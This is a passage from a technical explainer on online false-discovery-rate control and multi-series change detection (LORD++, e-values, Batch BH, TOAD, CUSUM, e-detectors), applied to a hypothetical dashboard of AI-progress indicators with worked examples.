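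*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces p-values with *e-values*, non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 while the old trend holds. A test raises an alarm when its e-value is at least 1 ÷ the test level. The guarantee holds even when tests are dependent, provided that each e-value's expected value given all past decisions is at most 1 while the old trend holds.

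Their procedures did well on one dataset with rare anomalies. It records the number of New York taxi passengers every half hour for seven months and has five known unusual periods, such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. With a 10% target, their e-LORD flagged 47 points, 8.5% of them outside the known periods. An earlier e-value procedure, e-LOND, flagged 33, with 6.1% outside.

The decaying-memory formulas that Zhang and colleagues offer as a remedy for alpha-death do not remove it. In a stretch without alarms, the test levels must still add up to at most 5%, so they shrink towards zero. With their rule for setting levels, tuned for a year of 480 tests, the level falls from about 0.0001 at the start to 0.00003 after one quiet year and 0.00000001 after five quiet years. These formulas gradually discount past alarms but still count past tests in full. Rebjock and colleagues discount both, which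 makes their floor possible.

Hao and colleagues instead add a random amount to each test level, drawn evenly between 0 and κ × α ÷ √t for test t, where the analyst chooses κ. The underlying procedure, such as LORD, runs as though the extra amount did not exist, so an alarm caused only by the extra amount earns no wealth. The combined procedure therefore catches everything the original would have caught, and sometimes more.

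With κ = 1 and a 5% target, the average extra amount after a year on the dashboard is 0.0011, enough to catch about 30% of breaks. It also adds about one false alarm in the first year, 2.4 over five years and 3.4 over ten. The expected total grows with the square root of the number of tests, more slowly than under a constant floor, but it starts so much higher that the total for the floor at δ = 0.99 would take about 80 years to overtake it.

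Hao and colleagues show that the ordinary FDR still settles at or below its target in the long run, as long as alarms keep arriving at a steady rate. During a long quiet stretch, every extra alarm is false. They also calculate how many times worse a missed effect must be than a false alarm to justify the extra alarms. The part of this ratio that comes from the quiet stretch is almost eight times as large when the stretch takes up 90% of the run as when it takes up half.

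## Correlated series, batches and late decisions

The online procedures described so far take independent tests one at a time and decide each one immediately. On a monthly dashboard, many series share causes, 40 results arrive on the same day, and some tests take longer than others to finish. Statisticians have adapted the procedures to each of these situations, but the adapted versions usually require stricter test levels.

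### Tests that share data

Dependence can spread across updates as well as within them. If an analyst tests each series on the average of its last three monthly readings, the January and February tests share two readings, and the January and April tests share none. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, call this pattern *local dependence*. A p-value may depend in any way on the most recent tests, but not on tests further back than a fixed lag. On the 40-series dashboard, the lag covers the two previous updates plus any tests already run in the current one, which comes to between 80 and 119 tests.

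Ignoring the dependence can push the FDR above its target. Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 tests in which neighbouring readings had a correlation of 0.5, fading with distance. SAFFRON's FDR rose far above its 5% target, but LORD++ stayed below the target, although no theorem guaranteed this.

The remedy of Zrnic and colleagues is to set each test level without using the results of any earlier test that might be related to the new one. They call those earlier tests the *conflict set*. Alarms in the conflict set earn no reward yet, but the levels of those tests still count against the budget. For LORD++, the estimated false share becomes

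sum of all test levels so far ÷ number of alarms outside the conflict set

With three-month averages, a January alarm doesn't affect the test levels until April, but the delay doesn't reduce the reward. As the lag grows, fewer alarms ever leave the conflict set, and the procedure behaves more like alpha-spending.

This version limits the mFDR to 5% if the p-value of an unchanged series remains valid given the decisions that set its test level. Fisher (2022), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, proves that the two procedures also limit the ordinary FDR under two further conditions. The p-values need not be independent, only positively dependent in a sense close to the PRDS condition for Benjamini–Hochberg, and a smaller p-value must never reduce the total number of alarms.

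Fisher also shows that a p-value can satisfy the validity condition only if it is independent of the information used to set its test level, or if it is larger than it needs to be. An analyst whose p-values are no larger than necessary should therefore fix all 40 levels for an update before seeing its data, using only alarms from earlier, unrelated updates. Benchmark records are harder to handle, because a lucky error may persist for one month or twenty, and no fixed lag is sure to cover it.

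LOND tolerates more dependence between tests. Zrnic and colleagues proved that it controls the FDR under positive dependence without any change, the first such guarantee for an online procedure. A "reshaped" version controls the FDR under any dependence by dividing the LOND level at test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, the same kind of sum that the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure uses. This divisor is 4.3 at the end of the dashboard's first month and 6.8 at the end of its first year, while the LOND levels themselves also shrink.

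### E-values and e-BH

E-values offer another way to handle arbitrary dependence. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 while the old trend holds. It is like the payoff of a bet against that trend. Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays 20 if the p-value is at most 5%, and nothing otherwise. While the old trend holds, the average payoff is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the payoff is an e-value.

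A *likelihood ratio* is a more informative e-value. It measures how many times more likely a reading is if the series has shifted by a certain amount than if the old trend holds. An uncorrected 5% test catches a shift of 2.8 standard deviations 80% of the time, which makes it the break in the running example. If the analyst considers upward and downward shifts equally likely, the e-value for a reading z standard deviations from the trend is

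e-value = ½ × [exp(2.8z − 3.92) + exp(−2.8z − 3.92)]

| Reading (z) | p-value | e-value | 1 ÷ e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.046 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 2.8 | 0.0051 | 25 | 0.040 |
| 3.23 | 0.0012 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 725 | 0.0014 |

While the old trend holds, an e-value of 20 or more can occur at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. The last column therefore gives valid p-values, but they are much more cautious than those in the second column.

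Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, turned this into a version of Benjamini–Hochberg called *e-BH*. For 40 series and a 5% target:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least 40 ÷ (0.05 × k), or 800 ÷ k.
3. Raise alarms for that e-value and every larger one.

As Wang notes, this is the same as running BH on 1 ÷ e-value. But e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence, without the extra divisor that BY needs. When there are R alarms, each false one adds 1 ÷ R to the false share. The rule allows an alarm only if its e-value is at least 800 ÷ R, so 1 ÷ R is at most the e-value ÷ 800. The e-value of an unchanged series averages at most 1, so each unchanged series adds at most 1 ÷ 800 to the FDR, and 40 of them add at most 5%. No step in this proof depends on how the series are related.

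The drawback of e-BH is lower power. In the earlier example with 40 p-values, BH raised five alarms. The e-values for those five readings, from the formula above, are about 200, 92, 54, 28 and 22. The thresholds are 800, 400, 267, 200 and 160, so e-BH raises none. More generally, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below its target, which reduces power and limits its use.

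The next table compares the chance of catching the standard break with a p-value and with this e-value, at the same test level.

| Test level | With a p-value | With the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no correction) | 80% | 53% |
| 0.00125 (Bonferroni, each month) | 34% | 11% |
| 0.000104 (Bonferroni, whole year) | 14% | 2% |

Other e-values do better at a single level. One that equals 800 when the p-value is at most 0.00125, and zero otherwise, has the same 34% chance of detecting a break as the p-value, but e-BH with such e-values is equivalent to Bonferroni. For a single month's readings with one or two breaks, Holm is the better choice, for the same reasons that favour it over BY.

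E-values are more useful when evidence builds up over several months. The analyst can keep the same bet, multiply each month's likelihood ratio into the total, and check the result every month without inflating the false alarm rate. If three readings in a row fall exactly 2.8 standard deviations above the old trend, the combined e-value is about 64,000. This calculation assumes a known starting month. E-detectors, covered in the next section, remove that assumption.

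### Online procedures with e-values

The simplest online procedure for e-values is e-LOND, from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023). It uses the LOND levels and raises an alarm when the e-value is at least 1 ÷ the level. It controls the FDR under any dependence, without a harmonic divisor, but the weights used to set the levels still have to shrink over time. With the common choice of 1 ÷ (t × (t + 1)) for test t, an alarm after a year without alarms on the dashboard requires an e-value of about 4.6 million, or a reading 7.1 standard deviations from the trend.

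The e-LORD procedure of Zhang and colleagues sets levels more flexibly. Each test uses up

test level ÷ (number of earlier alarms + 1)

of the 5% budget, and the costs may never add up to more than 5%. A test at the 0.001 level costs 0.001 if there have been no alarms, and 0.0002 if there have been four. LORD++ makes every past test cheaper whenever a new alarm arrives. In e-LORD the cost of a test never changes afterwards, so alarms make later tests cheaper but do not refill the budget. The reason for this caution is that, when e-values are strongly and positively correlated, one false alarm makes the next one more likely to be false as well.

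The analyst uses a fraction of the remaining budget on each test. With the settings in the simulations, that fraction rises towards twice its starting value during a run without alarms and falls after an alarm. A second procedure, e-SAFFRON, deducts from the budget only for tests with small e-values. In the simulation with correlated readings, both procedures had much higher power than e-LOND and kept the FDR below 5%. They need a stronger assumption than e-LOND does, because each e-value must average at most 1 given all past decisions.

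The researchers had to work to meet that assumption on real data when they tested the monthly Nasdaq stock index for price bubbles. The standard p-values for this problem are not valid given past decisions, so they built likelihood ratios and divided each one by an estimate of its expected value without a bubble. They calibrated this estimate on the first third of the data, which they assumed contained no bubble. At a 0.5% target, e-LOND detected only the first signs of a change, while e-LORD marked the whole period that the dot-com bubble influenced. e-LORD also continued to raise alarms after the crash, because prices remained more volatile than in the calibration period. An AI series that settled on a new trend would likewise keep triggering alarms until the analyst fitted the new trend.

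*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) presents two improvements to e-LOND. Both address the evidence that e-LOND wastes. If a test needs an e-value of 1,000 and gets 5,000, most of the excess has no effect.

- *Donation e-LOND* moves unused evidence from past tests to the new one. An alarm can give away what it doesn't need, and a test without an alarm can give away up to 1 unit of its e-value. The FDR proof still works because, as *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) explains for e-BH, it limits only the sum of the average e-values of the unchanged series, and not each one separately.
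- *Closed e-LOND* checks the new alarm against every possible set of unchanged series, and chooses the highest level that keeps the false share within the limit for all of them. A shortcut avoids listing every set, but processing a run of 3,000 tests still took about an hour on one processor core. The dashboard would take more than six years to produce that many tests, so computing time is no obstacle there.

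Both procedures raise every alarm that e-LOND raises, and neither is always better than the other. They also limit the expected value of the highest share of false alarms ever reached, a criterion called *SupFDR*. The limit therefore holds on any date, including one that a monitoring body chooses because of a surprising alarm.

On the New York taxi data, e-LOND flagged 8 points inside the known unusual periods, closed e-LOND flagged 10 and donation e-LOND flagged 16. In Zhang and colleagues' run on the same data, plain e-LOND flagged about 31 such points, which suggests that the settings can affect the count more than the improved versions of the method do.

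Donation also does little for a dashboard with few alarms. Before the first alarm, at most 1 unit of evidence in total is available for donation, which raises a test level by no more than about 5%. Alpha-death remains, and using e-values reduces power further. With the e-LORD levels from the previous section, the dashboard would catch fewer than 2% of breaks from a single reading.

### Testing a whole update together

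LORD++ depends on the order of the 40 series within an update. BH does not, but its monthly guarantee doesn't extend to the whole record. Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, combine the two. Their procedure, Batch BH, runs ordinary BH on each update but changes the target from one update to the next. An update uses up

BH target × R⁺ ÷ (R⁺ + alarms in all other updates)

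of the 5% budget. Here R⁺ is the number of alarms the update would have had if one of its p-values had been zero, for whichever p-value gives the largest count. It is usually one more than the actual number of alarms. With a single update, the fraction equals 1 and the procedure is plain BH. With one test per update, it is almost the same as LORD.

The analyst also needs a schedule for releasing the budget. The table uses weights proportional to 1 ÷ s² for month s, which is the schedule in the paper's simulations for small batches. The last two columns assume that the January update is the earlier example with 40 p-values.

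| BH target | No alarms | 3 alarms in January | 3 in January, 1 in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.04% | 3.04% | 3.04% |
| February | 0.76% | 0.82% | 0.82% |
| March | 0.34% | 0.96% | 1.52% |

The three January alarms hardly change February's target, because they don't reduce how much of the overall false discovery rate limit January's own update uses. They reduce how much February's update uses, which raises March's target. The February alarm then reduces how much January's update uses too.

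Under Batch BH, every series with the standard break has a 29% chance of detection in January if no other series raises an alarm. Under LORD++, the chance is 34% for the first series and 8% for the fortieth. After a year without alarms, the chance is 4% under Batch BH and 2.5% under LORD++, so batching does not prevent alpha-death. The schedule the researchers used for batches of 100 or more would be worse here, because it releases half of the budget in each of the first two updates. If neither produced an alarm, the target would be zero from the third month onwards.

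The FDR guarantee requires the p-values of unchanged series to be independent of each other and of all the others. It also requires that a smaller p-value never leads to fewer later alarms. The schedules in the table are not proven to meet this second requirement, but the researchers found that they almost always did in simulations. Another version allows positive dependence within an update if different updates are independent. Its target in month s is

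5% × weight for month s × (1 + past alarms ÷ 40)

so each past alarm raises the target by only 2.5% of its starting value. On a dashboard with few alarms, this amounts to dividing 5% among the months in advance and running BH on each month's share.

In simulations of 3,000 tests, Batch BH had more power than LORD at every share of real effects, except with batches of 10 when real effects were rare. Zrnic and colleagues also tested the procedures, with a 10% target for the false discovery rate, on credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent.

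| Procedure | Share of frauds found | Actual FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Batch BH, batches of 10 | 24% | 12.6% |
| Batch BH, batches of 100 | 30% | 10.2% |
| Batch BH, batches of 1,000 | 26% | 8.2% |
| LORD | 23% | 8.2% |

Larger batches were not always better, because a large batch also divides its target among more tests. Each run covered about 57,000 transactions, the number of tests the dashboard would run in 119 years.

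### Tests that overlap in time

Some indicators need more than one update to give a result. A test of chip sales might need two quarterly reports and take six months, while dozens of monthly tests start and finish. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan call this *asynchronous* testing. Many sequential tests need their significance level at the start, because it determines when they can stop, so the procedure must set the level before tests still in progress have results.

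Applying LORD++ only to the finished tests does not reliably control the FDR. If every test on the dashboard took a year, all of the first 480 would start before any had finished. Each would get the level of a first test, 0.00125, and in a year without breaks they would produce 0.6 false alarms on average. In a simulation by Zrnic and colleagues, this shortcut kept the FDR below its 5% target only when at least 40% of the tests had real effects.

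One solution is to put unfinished tests in the conflict set. The procedure deducts from the error allowance when each test starts, assumes that the test will raise no alarm, and adds the reward to the allowance if it does. Test levels are lower than they would be if each test waited for the previous one to finish, but the analyst gets more results per year.

The same framework lets an analyst retest an old p-value. Suppose a p-value of 0.003 raised no alarm at a level of 0.001, and a later alarm allows a level of 0.005. For an unchanged series whose p-value is known to be above 0.001, the chance that it is at or below 0.005 is (0.005 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.001), or 0.4%. This is below the new level of 0.5%, so the second test is valid, although it uses more of the budget.

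These procedures control the mFDR, which Zrnic and colleagues define as the average number of false alarms divided by the average number of alarms, counting zero alarms as one. They list as an advantage that separate teams can pool their alarms and stay within the limit, which works when alarms are common but can fail when they are rare. If twelve teams each watch unchanged series and each has a 5% chance of a single false alarm, every team has an mFDR of 5%. Together they expect 0.6 false alarms, and the pooled mFDR is over 50%.

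### Alarms that can come late

LOND and LORD decide each test for good when the p-value arrives. A warning body may be able to wait. Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, gives each test a deadline, up to which the analyst may still raise an alarm on it. The procedure, TOAD, works as follows:

1. Give each test a share of the 5% budget, with the shares of all tests adding up to 1.
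2. At each step, look at the new test together with the earlier ones whose deadlines have not passed.
3. Raise the largest possible set of alarms for which every p-value is at most 5% × its share × the total number of alarms, including old ones.

If every deadline is immediate, TOAD is a form of LOND. With a fixed number of tests, equal shares and no deadlines, it gives the same final result as BH. TOAD also raises every alarm that the positive-dependence version of Batch BH raises, and usually more.

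TOAD can add alarms late but never withdraws one, because each test keeps its share no matter how many tests follow. Rerunning BH on all the data so far can withdraw earlier alarms.

With a three-month deadline, a January reading on the dashboard would stay open through the April update, and the analyst would have up to 160 tests open at once. Suppose the analyst plans 480 tests over one year, with equal shares. Each p-value must then be at most 0.000104 times the number of alarms.

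| Update | Smallest new p-value | Alarms under LOND | Alarms under TOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.00025 | none | none |
| February | 0.00010 | February | February |
| March | 0.00020 | February, March | January, February, March |

In March, three p-values together meet a threshold of 0.00031, and the January reading becomes an alarm two months late. If the March result had come in May instead, the January decision would already have been final.

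The gain from waiting is small when breaks are rare. One other alarm on record raises the chance of catching a break from 14% to 18%, and three others raise it to 23%. The dashboard raises about 0.6 alarms a year at these levels, so in most years there is no other alarm to wait for. A deadline helps more when one event, such as a major model release, breaks the trend in many series over a few months.

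TOAD controls the FDR under positive dependence. For any other dependence, the analyst must divide the levels by a sum like the one in BY, which is 6.8 for 480 tests. The divided levels are stricter than a full-year Bonferroni correction until the seventh alarm. Xu and colleagues also describe an e-value version, e-TOAD, and use donated evidence to make it more powerful.

In TOAD, later evidence comes from other tests, and the January p-value never changes, even if the same series keeps running above its old trend. If a series stays 2.8 standard deviations off the trend from January to April, a Bonferroni correction for the whole year has a 45% chance of raising an alarm on at least one of the four readings. A single test on the average of all four, at the same level, has a 96% chance. Analysts can also test such averages in TOAD if they give each test its own share of the budget, fix the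 shares in advance and set a level that allows for the overlap between windows.

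## Change detectors across many series

A lasting trend break moves every later reading off the old trend, but testing each month's reading separately ignores most of that evidence. Suppose a series rises by one standard deviation and stays there. Under a Bonferroni correction for the whole year, a reading must lie 3.88 standard deviations from the trend to trigger an alarm. Each month's reading has only a 0.2% chance of that, so the average wait for an alarm is about 500 months. The average of 16 readings has a quarter of the noise of a single one, so the same shift puts it four of its own standard deviations from the trend.

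The analyst doesn't know when a shift began, and so doesn't know which month to start averaging from. Starting too early dilutes the shift with ordinary readings, starting too late leaves out evidence, and trying every start month multiplies the tests. Change detectors keep one running score per series that covers every possible start month, and they set the alarm threshold high enough to account for searching over all of them.

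### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The two classic scores are CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, and Shiryaev–Roberts, which dates from the 1960s. Both use the likelihood ratio L of each reading, as the e-values in the previous section did. For an upward shift of one standard deviation and a reading z standard deviations above the old trend,

L = exp(z − 0.5)

A reading more than half a standard deviation above the trend makes L larger than 1 and counts towards a break. Any lower reading counts against one. Both scores start at zero, and the analyst updates them every month:

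- CUSUM: new score = max(old score, 1) × L
- Shiryaev–Roberts: new score = (old score + 1) × L

In the next table, the series follows its old trend for two months and shifts upward in the third.

| Month | Reading (z) | L | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 4.54 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 2.72 | 6.77 |
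| 5 | 1.8 | 3.67 | 9.97 | 28.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.82 | 18.2 | 53.8 |

No reading in the table would raise an alarm in a 5% test, but both scores climb quickly after the break. CUSUM multiplies the likelihood ratios from whichever start month gives the largest product. In month 6 the best start is month 3, and the score is 2.23 × 1.22 × 3.67 × 1.82 = 18.2. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the products for all six possible start months. Textbooks usually write CUSUM as a sum of logarithms, which in month 6 gives ln 18.2 = 2.9.

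An alarm threshold of b guarantees an ARL of at least b months. While the old trend holds, L averages 1, so the Shiryaev–Roberts score rises by one a month on average, and the CUSUM score never exceeds it. Whatever rule the analyst uses to stop, the average score at stopping is therefore at most the average number of months elapsed. If the analyst stops when the score reaches b, the average wait must be at least b months.

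The ARL is an average, so it can hide a high chance of early false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm in the first month half the time, and after 2,000 months otherwise, has an ARL of about 1,000 months. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that scores like these two exclude such rules. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within t months is at most t ÷ 1,000, or 1.2% in the first year.

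Which score is better depends on the break date. According to Halme and Koivunen, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given ARL. In their simulation of a half-standard-deviation shift, all the detectors were slowest when the change came at the start, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster than CUSUM for later changes. Later changes matter more on a dashboard that runs for years, because most of its breaks come late.

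Both scores also assume a particular size and direction of shift. If the real shift is less than half the assumed one, the evidence shrinks on average after the break instead of growing. Analysts can hedge by averaging scores that assume different shifts, since an average of valid scores is also valid. The running example needs one score for upward breaks and one for downward breaks. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended the approach to data without a known distribution and showed that the classic scores are special cases. The approach also covers a change in growth rate, which moves the series further from its old trend every month. The analyst computes a separate product for each possible start month, using a deviation that grows from that month, and adds the products up.

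### The conflict between run length and the false discovery rate

Running one detector per series brings back the multiple comparisons problem. With a threshold of 240, the average time to a first false alarm is at least 240 months for each series. Across a dashboard of 40 series, the average time to the first false alarm on any of them may be six months.

A higher threshold delays alarms, but it cannot limit the FDR at every possible reporting date. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of 100%. If no trend ever breaks and the average time to the first alarm is finite, an alarm will eventually come, and it will be false. Reporting when that first alarm comes gives an FDR and an FWER of 100% and a PFER of at least 1.

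If nothing changes, the FDR at a dashboard's first alarm is 100%, however long that alarm takes to arrive. This is true even with an ARL of 10,000 months, more than 800 years. Waiting for five alarms before reporting does not help, because all five would be false.

Monthly Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the FDR at 5% on any date the analyst picks in advance, but a body that issues warnings publishes when there is an alarm, so the guarantee doesn't cover its publication dates.

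A method can limit the FDR at every reporting date only if, when nothing changes, there is some chance that it never raises an alarm. LORD++ meets this condition, but this leads to alpha-death. Halme and Koivunen describe the same drawback in change detection, where existing procedures that limit the worst-case FDR run CUSUM with thresholds that rise over time, so a late change can take very long to detect.

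### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that lets the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. They call it *error over patience* (EOP):

EOP = largest possible value of (error rate at the time of the report ÷ expected months of monitoring before the report)

The error rate can be the FDR, FWER or PFER. The largest value is taken over all possible break dates and all reporting rules with a finite average duration. A reporting rule may use all the data the analyst has seen so far, on every series, but no future data. Two such rules are "report at the first alarm" and "report at the third alarm or after five years, whichever comes first".

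If the EOP for the FDR is at most α, the FDR of any report is at most α times the expected number of months before it. A body that wants an FDR of at most 5% over 60 months therefore sets α = 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 0.00083 a month. The FDR limit is then 1% for a reporting rule that lasts 12 months on average and 10% for one that lasts 120 months. The limit reaches 100% at 1,200 months, where it no longer restricts anything. The average time to the first alarm on a dashboard where nothing changes is therefore at least 1,200 months.

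The limit also applies to anyone who waits for several alarms. Suppose a body reports as soon as five series have alarms, and at most two trends have really broken. At least three of the five alarms (60%) are then false, so the average wait must be at least 60% of 1,200 months, or 720 months. If the same limit applies to the PFER instead, the average wait must be at least 3 × 1,200 = 3,600 months.

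These figures are averages over many hypothetical runs of the dashboard. If nothing has changed, any alarm is false, and the 5% limits how often one goes out within the 60 months.

The permitted error could also grow more slowly than time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show how to build such a version, but it gives less weight to later start months. If the permitted error grew with the square root of time, a break in month 60 would need about 15 times as much evidence as one in month 1. If it grows in proportion to time, the threshold stays the same after any number of quiet years.

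### E-detectors and the two rules

The procedures that limit the EOP use *e-detectors*. An e-detector is a non-negative running score that starts at zero and, as long as the old trend holds, satisfies

average score at the time of the report ≤ average number of months before the report

for every reporting rule with a finite average duration. An e-value has a fixed limit of 1, while the limit for an e-detector rises by 1 every month. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, in the form given above, are both e-detectors.

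Dandapanthula and Ramdas give two rules for a dashboard with K series, each with its own e-detector:

- *e-d-Bonferroni* raises an alarm on every series with a score of at least K ÷ α.
- *e-d-BH* sorts the scores from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank r at which the score is at least K ÷ (α × r), and raises alarms for that series and every one ranked above it.

For 40 series, a horizon of 60 months and a 5% error budget, K ÷ α = 40 × 60 ÷ 0.05 = 48,000. The e-d-Bonferroni threshold is 48,000 for every series, and the e-d-BH threshold is 48,000 ÷ r. The scores in this example are invented.

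| Rank | Score | e-d-Bonferroni threshold | e-d-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| 2 | 26,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 17,500 | 48,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 900 | 48,000 | 9,600 |
| **Alarms** | | **0** | **3** |

Three readings in a row can reach a score of 48,000, because the evidence multiplies. The three that gave an e-value of 64,000 for a known start month give a score of at least 64,000 whichever month the break came, if the analyst averages an upward and a downward score.

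The proof that e-d-BH limits the FDR follows the one for e-BH except in the last step. With N alarms at the time of the report, each false alarm adds 1 ÷ N to the false share, and 1 ÷ N is at most α × the series' score ÷ K. The score of an unchanged series averages at most the expected number of months before the report, whereas in e-BH it averages at most 1. There are at most K unchanged series, so the FDR is at most α times that expected number of months.

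For e-d-Bonferroni, each false alarm adds 1 to the count instead of 1 ÷ N to the share. That series has a score of at least K ÷ α, so 1 is at most α × score ÷ K. The remaining steps are the same and give a limit on the PFER.

A series can only cause a false alarm before its trend breaks, so the full bound counts only those months. If 20 of the 40 trends break after 12 months, the FDR limit for a report at month 60 is 3% instead of 5%. This holds even if the analyst doesn't know the break dates.

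The choice between the rules matters most for the time to the first false alarm. Under e-d-Bonferroni, this time averages at least 1,200 months, whatever happens in the other series. Under e-d-BH, true alarms lower the threshold for the other series, and with up to four real breaks the guaranteed minimum average falls to 1,200 ÷ 5 = 240 months.

On a dashboard with few breaks, monthly Benjamini–Hochberg gained little over Bonferroni because two breaks rarely came in the same month. This is less of a problem with e-detectors, because a broken series keeps a high score as long as it stays off its old trend. A break in March can then lower the threshold for detecting one in June. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 series in which ten trends broke at time 101 and ten more at time 201, and e-d-BH kept its advantage for the second group.

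Both this advantage and the guarantee disappear if the analyst fits a new trend and restarts the score after each alarm. The theorem allows each series one break and covers only the alarms that stand at the time of the report. The rule withdraws an alarm when the score falls back below its threshold, so the limit may not hold for a public record of every warning ever issued. A proof for series that break repeatedly, or that leave the dashboard after an alarm, would have to account for the errors that accumulate over successive decisions.

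With e-d-BH, an analyst has some freedom to choose the error level after seeing the scores, which ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg does not allow. On average, the false share divided by the chosen level is still at most the expected number of months of monitoring. But this average is taken over both the data and the analyst's choice, so it gives no limit for the cases in which the analyst chose a particular level.

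A body that needs to know only that something has changed, not which series, can use a simpler rule that adds the scores and raises a single alarm when the total reaches 48,000. Scores of 30,000, 12,000 and 8,000 would trigger this alarm, but e-d-BH would not flag any of the three series.

### What shared data does to the scores

The proof does not assume that the series are independent, so the limits hold even when one model release moves ten benchmarks at once. But each score must remain valid given the history of every series on the dashboard. Before a break, the expected value of L given that history must be at most 1.

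In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's example of how this can fail, a second series always shows the first one's next reading. An analyst who watches both could report just before an unusually high or low reading arrives. Something similar would happen if one indicator included a company's announced benchmark score a month before another included an evaluator's figure for the same model.

Persistent records are a more common problem on an AI dashboard. Suppose a record score contains a lucky error of 1.5 standard deviations and stands for eleven months. If the analyst treats each month as a new reading, an upward-only score for a shift of one standard deviation grows by a factor of exp(1.5 − 0.5) = 2.72 every month. In the eleventh month it passes 48,000, a threshold meant to hold for a century, so a single measurement error raises an alarm. The analyst should update the score only when there is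 a new measurement, or compute L from the distribution of each reading given the previous ones. The researchers used the second method in an experiment with counts that depended on the previous count.

If the shape of the noise is unknown, a cruder factor also works, with L = 1.5 when the reading is above the old trend and L = 0.5 when it is below. This requires only that the noise is symmetric around the trend, given the past, and a single extreme reading cannot dominate the score. But the score grows slowly. A Shiryaev–Roberts score that starts at zero needs 24 consecutive months above the trend to pass 48,000.

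### Alternatives with different guarantees

Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, developed a method for settings such as hospital monitoring, where an alarm doesn't stop the process. They keep each CUSUM chart running after an alarm and cap it at an upper limit, so that it can fall again if the series returns to normal. In their example, a series was abnormal from time 20 to time 60. The capped chart signalled from 33 to 66, while an uncapped one signalled until 86. A chart that restarted after each alarm signalled at four separate times and did not show when the abnormal period ended.

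One way to decide which charts count as alarms is to compute a p-value for each, the probability that an unchanged series would have a chart at least that high by that date, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. If the series are independent, this limits the FDR at each fixed date. An alarm counts as false if the series has been normal since monitoring began, or since its chart was last at zero. The limit doesn't cover alarms on series that have returned to normal but whose charts are still high, which a dashboard would produce if a surge in chip purchases faded.

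Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, also limit the FDR at each fixed date but allow dependence. Their procedure, SHEREF, converts each Shiryaev–Roberts score into an e-value by dividing it by the number of months so far, then applies e-BH. For 40 series and a 5% target, the threshold for rank r in month t is 800 × t ÷ r. At rank 1 that is 9,600 after one year and 48,000 after five, so it is lower than the e-d-BH threshold until the 60-month horizon and higher afterwards.

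Series can also enter and leave under SHEREF. The analyst sets K to the largest number of series on the dashboard at any one time, so replacing a benchmark that models have mastered with a new one doesn't raise the threshold. The decision to add a series may depend on past data but not on the series' future readings, so an analyst can't add one after hearing that its next value will be surprising.

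In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 100 active sensors and a 5% target, the highest FDR at any date was 0.5%, which suggests that the basic version is much too cautious. In about 24% of the decisions not to raise an alarm, the sensor had already changed. A boosted version, which assumes independence over time and positive dependence between sensors, reduced this to 15%, with an FDR of 4.5%. The best older method in the comparison had 36%.

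Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a version that limits the ordinary FDR at every reporting date, and the limit does not loosen over time. It replaces each e-detector with an *e-process*, a score that averages at most 1 however long the monitoring lasts. The thresholds fall to 800 ÷ r, but the analyst must split a total weight of 1 among all possible start months. With a common choice of weights, 1 ÷ (j × (j + 1)) for start month j, the evidence from that month alone must reach 800 × j × (j + 1) to raise an alarm at rank 1. This is 44,800 for a break in month 7, slightly below the e-detector's 48,000, and 2.9 million for a break in month 60. This version therefore suffers from alpha-death again, because the weights must add up to a finite total.

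Bayesian procedures start from an assumption about how often breaks happen. At the dashboard's rate of 4 breaks in 480 tests, each series has a 1 in 120 chance of breaking in any month. Suppose an analyst looks only for upward breaks, and two readings in a row are 2.8 standard deviations above the trend. The probability of a break rises from under 1% to 30% after the first reading and to 96% after the second. Halme and Koivunen report that using the same probability threshold for every series controls the FDR, so a threshold of 95% would raise an alarm after two such readings, one fewer than e-d-BH would need for a single broken series. The guarantee is an average over the assumed break dates, so it depends on the assumption being right.

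### The first-report experiment

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared six procedures under the rule that a warning body is most likely to follow, reporting at the first alarm. They simulated 100 independent series for up to 400 readings, with normally distributed noise and shifts of half a standard deviation. The error budget was 5%, so the thresholds were 800,000 for e-d-Bonferroni and 800,000 ÷ r for e-d-BH. They ran each setting 3,000 times, recorded the alarms in the first report of each run, and counted a run with no alarms as an empty report.

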